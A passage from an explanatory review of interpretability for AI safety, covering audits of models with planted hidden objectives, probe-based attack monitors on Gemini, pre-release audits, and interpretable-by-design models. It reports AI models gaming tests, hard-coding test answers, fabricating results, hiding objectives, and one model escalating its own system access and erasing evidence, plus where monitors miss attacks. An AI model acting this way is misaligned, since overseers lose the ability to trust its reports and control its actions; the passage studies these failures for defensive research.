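| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
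| User persona sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer), with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The second model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

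Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. Five such tools averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty scored 11 points below ordinary chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, were among the best. SAEs and the logit lens added little on any type of model. But text completion reached 86.6% on the same models, perhaps because a model trained on documents tends to reproduce them without the chat format.

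With the stricter training against confession, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than no tool. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. The SAE had revealed something true, but the agent succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 audits) and the best questioning techniques (15).

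The agent was responsible for some of the failures. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed it up. The tools also read activations from only 50 general prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. The scores therefore reflect both the tool and how the researchers set it up, and a better setup might raise them.

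Other tests on planted objectives look more favourable to SAEs. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained two models to promote a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse, among other hidden objectives. They fitted an SAE to the part of each model's activations that features from a set of reference models could not explain. They ranked the SAE's features by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the objective than in control transcripts. The feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. However, the method needs transcripts in which the objective is already visible, and a person who read a few recommendations of Lunaria Mousse would probably have noticed the pattern too.

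### Probes as monitors on Gemini

Monitoring is easier than auditing because the operator knows in advance what to detect. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

Having a language model read every request is expensive. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much because it reuses activations that Gemini has to compute anyway. But the simplest kind is a linear probe that averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, and it misses attacks in long prompts. Suppose ten tokens of an attack score 5 each, and a million tokens of harmless code around them score −1 each. The average is almost exactly −1, so the probe doesn't detect the attack.

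The probe Kramár and colleagues selected instead computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which would be 5 in this example. They trained it only on short prompts, whereas training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

| Type of input | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
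| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
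| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe is about as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash on many kinds of input, but it misses twice as many attacks that are spread over several turns or disguised as stories. Another design missed only 4% of the disguised attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

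Even a low false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If a service received 10 million short requests, of which 1,000 were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 914 attacks and flag about 70,000 harmless requests. Only about 1% of the flagged requests would be attacks.

One remedy is to combine the two monitors, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model reads only the uncertain ones. When the probe passed on about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone. With another setting, it still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the saving is so large that the ranking hardly matters. Kramár and colleagues cite similar results from Hoagy Cunningham and co-authors at Anthropic.

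These monitors need only decodable information that keeps tracking harmful requests. Their error rates apply only to user requests. A probe for deception by the model itself would be harder to build and test because nobody has a large collection of confirmed deceptions by a deployed model, whereas security experts can label examples of attacks.

### What developers report before release

Developers also use interpretability tools to examine new models before release, and describe some results in system cards, which are reports on how a model behaves in tests. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that outside auditors generally can't see the internals of models before release. Most of this evidence therefore comes from the developers.

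The best-known case involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

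This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it comes from an intervention, but the change could still be a side effect of pushing the activations in an unusual direction. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such work. Steering in random directions would help rule out such a side effect.

Bazzani and Mossing report two more recent examples from Anthropic's audits, which used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe activations in sentences. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was sometimes reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading. In the other example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself greater access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts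 of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless.

Mythos Preview's removal of evidence was visible in its actions. The NLA added an account of the model's motive, which nobody can check independently. A person reading the transcript might well have guessed the same motive, and so might the NLA, which makes many false statements and can draw on its own knowledge. The grader example is more informative because the text gave no obvious hint of the idea.

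*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use interpretability tools to look for unspoken test awareness, reasoning about graders and negative emotions. No one knows the right answers in these cases, and the cards hedge most of their examples. That caution is appropriate, and it means a release decision shouldn't rest on these examples alone. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

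### Judging tools by concrete tasks

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, after finding its own progress and that of others disappointing. It now starts from a practical goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and chooses a proxy task on today's models to measure progress towards that goal. It tries simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and turns to more complex ones only when those fail.

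The team's experience with SAEs explains the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. These measurements improved, but no one could tell how a given error affected an SAE's usefulness. Tests on concrete tasks were more informative. The team had expected a classifier built on SAE features to cope better with new kinds of data, but it mostly did not. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws the same lesson from Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering, with a direction taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts, worked better than more complex methods. The team still regards SAEs as powerful tools for discovering things nobody was looking for.

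One critic of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued on the Alignment Forum that choosing research by its expected payoff steers people away from important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how his theory would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both arguments are about which research to pursue, and neither is a reason to trust a tool that has failed on every task tried so far.

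A more serious problem is that a tool can succeed at a proxy task without advancing the real goal. The team describes a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such thoughts but fail on a model that deceived strategically.

### Problems that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may mislead in a similar way. Google DeepMind's list of suitable proxy tasks includes predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a test on behaviours that nobody had planted.

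Researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for surprising behaviour. An agent then edited each prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing the function `randomNum(10, 2)`, which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The original parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. A full investigation like this cost between $1 and $2.

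The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour, half of them true. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also question an activation oracle, read an NLA's descriptions or look up SAE features.

None of the tools helped. The change in AUROC on Gemma ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across several settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

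The tools changed some predictions, but about as often for the worse as for the better. Their output usually included both the behaviour and the thing the edit would change, but almost never connected them. For claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions included the causal link 0.6% of the time.

This helps explain why the same tools do better on planted secrets. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave an idea in its activations that has no source in the prompt. An auditor can find a Taboo model's secret word by looking for a concept that is active just before the model answers but appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was in the prompt, so nothing looked out of place, and the auditor needed to know which of the many things in the prompt had caused it. The AuditBench results are consistent with this, since the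 value of internal tools depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden each behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also examined the defence that such tools are meant for suggesting ideas. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model behaved as it did, and described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. The right explanation was among the first three guesses in 74 of 80 attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have included hints. An investigator with three plausible guesses also still has to find out which is right. Even so, future claims that a tool has suggested something new should include a comparison with what a model can guess from a description of the behaviour.

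Bazzani and Mossing have some evidence on the other side. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result and did not admit it. Nobody had trained it to do this. NLA descriptions of the invented passages sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. But the test included only cases of fabrication, so it doesn't measure how often such phrases would also appear in descriptions of honest answers. The results also varied widely between NLA training runs.

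The negative result also has limits. Opus 4.8 is far more capable than Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B, and may be able to predict much of what they do from the transcript alone. A developer auditing its best model has no stronger model to make the predictions, so the tools might add more in that case. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude interventions on the model's activations, because those would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against the kind of steering Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5.

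Every behaviour in the study also had a cause that someone could find by editing a prompt, so explaining it didn't require an interpretability tool. Developers most want these tools for questions that prompt edits can't settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The tools might do better on those questions, but researchers have no known answers to check them against.

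## Building interpretability in during training

The tools described so far try to recover structure that the model wasn't trained to have. The alternative is to train a model so that some of its structure is readable from the start. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in a 2019 paper about high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that if an explanation matched an opaque model on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the errors may concern a patient or a defendant.

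The first half of the argument assumes that it is practical to run the explanation in place of the model. OpenAI's most readable models need far more computing power than opaque ones of similar ability, so a perfect readable copy of a large model could be valuable but too slow to replace it.

An explanation can be exact about one aspect of a model without reproducing the whole model, which the second half of Rudin's argument assumes it must do. For example, "the output does not depend on *t*" is true of the film-review network on every input, although it leaves out nearly everything else. An explanation can also include its error, preferably for each case, as attribution graphs do with their error terms. An average error is not much help, because if a readable stand-in agrees with the model on 95% of cases, a judge still can't tell whether the present case is one of the other 5%. Rudin's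 argument is therefore strong against explaining a model's decision with a rough imitation of the model, but weaker against narrow claims and explanations that report their error case by case.

### Guide Labs' five conditions

Guide Labs, which sells interpretable models, published a newer version of the argument in August 2026. According to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, the San Francisco startup has raised $9 million. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, co-wrote the 2018 paper that tested saliency maps.

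Madsen and colleagues, the company's researchers, argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions. Nothing in it asks for representations that split into meaningful units, or for a sensible response when part of the input is missing. Post-hoc methods assume that such structure exists and try to find it. The researchers want developers to train a model until its explanations meet five conditions:

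1. *Nativeness.* The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement.* The explanation predicts how much the output will change when someone changes one of those variables, within a stated tolerance.
3. *Validity.* The changes used to test the explanation are of a kind that the model met in training.
4. *Interpretation.* The description of each variable is accurate.
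5. *Coverage.* The variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A variable labelled "sports" could meet the first three and fail the fourth if it also carried information about gender. Its measured effect on the output would be accurate, but a reader would misunderstand what caused that effect.

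These conditions are also a useful checklist for post-hoc tools. For example, probes fail on agreement, and ablation to zero often fails on validity. But Madsen and colleagues go too far when they attribute the failures of post-hoc methods to ordinary training alone. They show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee a readable structure, but one could still form sometimes. The addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are some evidence that this happens, since nobody trained that model to be readable in this way.

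### An exact split of the output

Guide Labs applied the conditions to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Most of it is a transformer backbone. In an ordinary model, the backbone's final activation *h* goes straight to a last step that scores every possible token. Steerling has a concept module in between, which splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*.

The first part, *k*, is a sum of vectors for known concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The second, *u*, is the same kind of sum for concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual *r* is whatever remains, so *r* = *h* − *k* − *u*. Because the last step is linear, the score of a token with output weights *w* splits in the same way:

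score = *k*·*w* + *u*·*w* + *r*·*w*.

Each known concept has its own share of *k*·*w*, and the split is exact. But it is exact only because the residual is defined as the remainder, so it would be exact for any set of concepts. In the film-review network, for example, review A has the activation (2, 4), the output weights are (2, 0) and the output is 4. Suppose someone adds a concept called "mentions the plot", with a strength of 1, and picks its vector at random.

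| Vector for "mentions the plot" | Concept's contribution | Residual | Residual's contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| (−1, 5) | −2 | (3, −1) | 6 | 4 |

Both rows add up exactly, though the concept raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. Anyone could attach such a split to a finished model. The split also predicts the effect of removing a concept only if the residual stays fixed. In the first row, removing the concept and keeping the residual at (1, 1) lowers the output to 2, as the split predicts. If the residual is recalculated, it absorbs the missing vector and the output stays at 4.

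Whether the concepts mean anything therefore depends on how Guide Labs trained the model. During training, the module randomly drops parts of the residual, so the model can't rely on it too heavily. Another part of the training rewards the module for detecting concepts that labels mark as present in a passage. The labels don't say which token expresses the concept, so the module combines its estimates *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the separate tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

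1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

Two tokens with estimates of 0.5 each give a combined estimate of 0.75. This rule is satisfied no matter where in the passage the concept becomes active, so the labels support claims about a passage better than claims about a single word.

To obtain the labels, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. In a pilot study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well names fitted them. Automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names of similar concepts. This is good evidence that the names suit the groups of text, but the study did not test what Steerling's variables encoded after training.

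### How much the named concepts explain

After the last stage of pretraining, the concept module accounted for 0.876 of the output by the researchers' measure, which compares the sizes of the three contributions:

(|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*|) / (|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*| + |*r*·*w*|).

This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which number about 100,000 according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. They are trained to reconstruct whatever the known concepts leave out, so they could bring the figure close to 1 even if the known concepts contributed little. Researchers have to work out what each one means after training by looking at the tokens it promotes. Interpreting this part of Steerling's output is therefore much like interpreting an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder, except that Steerling's concepts were trained along with the model.

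Guide Labs reports in its announcement, *Steerling-8B*, that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues compared small models trained with and without a residual, the models without one lost so much ability that they kept it. Training without a residual would have automatically raised the measure to 1.

Meeting the fourth condition is harder still. A language model rated how well each known concept's label matched the tokens the concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. This test would not reveal a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. Earlier concept models leaked information in this way when their parts were trained together, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that training the final step on true concept values might be the only way to avoid it. Steerling's developers partly followed this advice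 by replacing the module's estimates with the true labels early in training. They gradually reduced this to half of the time and later to zero, because no labels exist when people use the model. A penalty also discourages overlap between the known and unlabelled concepts, but it detects only linear relations.

Steerling has two other ways of explaining its outputs. One ranks the input tokens by their influence. Steerling is trained to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, so its training inputs very often contain a marker for "no information here". Replacing a word with this marker therefore meets the validity condition better than replacing it with zeros would. But the researchers use integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from the marker to the word. They write that the model was trained on the states along this path, although its inputs normally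 contain either the marker or the word, never a blend of the two.

The other method finds passages in the training data that resemble the output. It uses a separate model to represent the stored passages. The researchers say that a passage's similarity to the output does not show that it caused the output.

The main limit is the backbone, the transformer that determines which concepts are active. The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters, and most of the other 96% belong to the backbone. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable. Steerling can show that a concept such as "legal advice" raised the score of a word, but not why the backbone activated that concept. If the backbone computed a plan to mislead the user, the plan might appear in the module only as concepts for the topic of the next sentence.

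### What Steerling gives up in ability

The researchers report that Steerling scores within about 10% of similar open models on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The base models are pretrained, and the instruct models are also trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model, average of seven benchmarks | Instruct model, average of six benchmarks |
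|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% below them, though it is almost 16 points behind OLMo 2. The instruct version is 26% below the average of the others. All the other models are also well behind the best models of 2026. The comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept module, because the models differ in data, training and computing power.

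A better test trains the same kind of model with and without the module, which Madsen and colleagues did at smaller sizes over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed performance penalty that does not grow with scale. Their results support the claim that the penalty does not grow, but it shrank rather than staying fixed, since loss fell faster with added computing power in the models that had the module. The researchers suggest that this is partly an artefact, because a library of 33,000 concepts is very large relative to a small model. In a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, the library makes up about 89% of all the parameters. Their formula also predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the 2.72 it reached, but there was no opaque model of the same size to compare it with.

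Independent tests of Steerling's explanations are hard to find. Classmethod ran the model on a desktop machine, which shows that outsiders can use it but not that its explanations are faithful. In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, one commenter objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This objection is too strong as stated, because an active concept does add to the scores. But the backbone could reach its decision in some other way and then activate whichever concepts produce the right words. A useful outside test would be to change the backbone's activations and check whether the reported concepts explain the new output.

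### Models with very few connections

OpenAI's approach makes the whole network easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can follow them.

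To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the network fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the model was using the circuit.

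The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is positive after any opening quotation mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which gives the right closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. In a simplified version, each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. With two opening brackets in 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. With two in 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake the long nested list for a flat one.

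Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is among the best evidence for any explanation in this field, because they used the circuit to predict an error that people would not have expected from the model's ordinary behaviour.

The researchers studied only three circuits by hand, though, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day. Fixing the rest of the network at its average is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces those activations with values from other inputs, and in early experiments it was much harder for the circuits to pass. The components are also connected to the rest of the model. The main ones in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217.

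*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This makes it more plausible that sparsity helps throughout a network, not only in a few chosen circuits. But one weight can take part in many circuits, so the separate explanations still have to be combined.

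Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when zeros are scattered through the blocks. Better software could help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

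### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Since nobody is likely to build a leading model this way, Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They leave the dense model as it is and train a new sparse model next to it, along with bridges that translate activations between the two:

1. Before each attention or MLP layer, one half of a bridge predicts the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the other half does the reverse.
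2. Training reduces the error in both directions.
3. Some runs begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Training rewards these mixed runs for giving the same output as the dense model.
4. To test the result, a researcher changes a readable unit in the sparse model, translates the change across a bridge and applies it to the dense model.

In one test, the researchers changed the unit that represents the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change to the dense model, it sharply raised the model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, the probability moved in the right direction but less steeply.

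The mixed runs are a stricter test than matching activations alone, because each model must be able to continue from the other's state. But the two models could still take different routes to the same answer, which is the main objection to replacement models. The two interventions are some evidence against this, but they involve four-layer models and units chosen by hand. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and suggest building a bridged model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, instead of trying to cover everything a large model does.

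### Further training of a finished model

Developers could also train a finished model further to make it more readable. This costs much less than starting again, but it changes the model. Madsen and colleagues say that their conditions can apply to such training "with weaker guarantees", because it has to reorganise representations that have already formed. They cite earlier work that trained finished models on inputs with some words hidden, so that inputs with missing words would no longer be unfamiliar.

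After Steerling's main training on 1.2 trillion tokens, adding a concept's vector to the backbone's activations did not reliably make the model write about that concept. About a third of the rarer concepts never became active, no matter how large the added vector was. Although the concept module had been present from the start of training, the backbone had never been trained on activations changed in this way.

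The researchers then added short training phases that inserted concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing related words. They continued training the same model with and without these phases, for 10 billion tokens each. A combined score for how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was rose from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2, while results on five ability benchmarks were almost the same. So fairly little further training can make a model respond better to this kind of control without an obvious loss of ability. However, Steerling already had a concept module, and an ordinary model would need more extensive changes.

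Further training also changes what a successful intervention shows. If a model without this training starts to write about a topic when someone adds a vector, that is some evidence that the model already used that direction. If developers have trained the model to respond to the vector, the same result may show only that the training worked. Any explanation would describe the new model, so an auditor who wanted to know why the original had behaved badly could not assume that the further training had preserved the cause.

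### The guarantees and their price

Built-in methods can offer some guarantees because the designer decides what the network can do. A zero weight in a sparse model proves that one unit has no direct effect on another, whereas a post-hoc tool that finds no effect may have missed it. Steerling guarantees that the contributions and the residual add up to the score of every token. Its list of known concepts also stays the same across training runs, which removes one source of disagreement between explanations. Two runs could still use the concepts differently, though, and none of this guarantees that a label is right or that a model has no hidden aim.

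The concept module would add little computation to the largest models, because with the same library it would make up less than 1% of their parameters. The greater burdens are labelling trillions of tokens and accepting any loss of ability, which nobody can estimate well for the largest models because tests stop at 8 billion parameters. Developers would also have to choose the module before training begins, so it can't give the same guarantees for models that people already use. Weight sparsity makes much more of the computation interpretable, but it takes at least 100 times as much computation, which is too much for a leading model.
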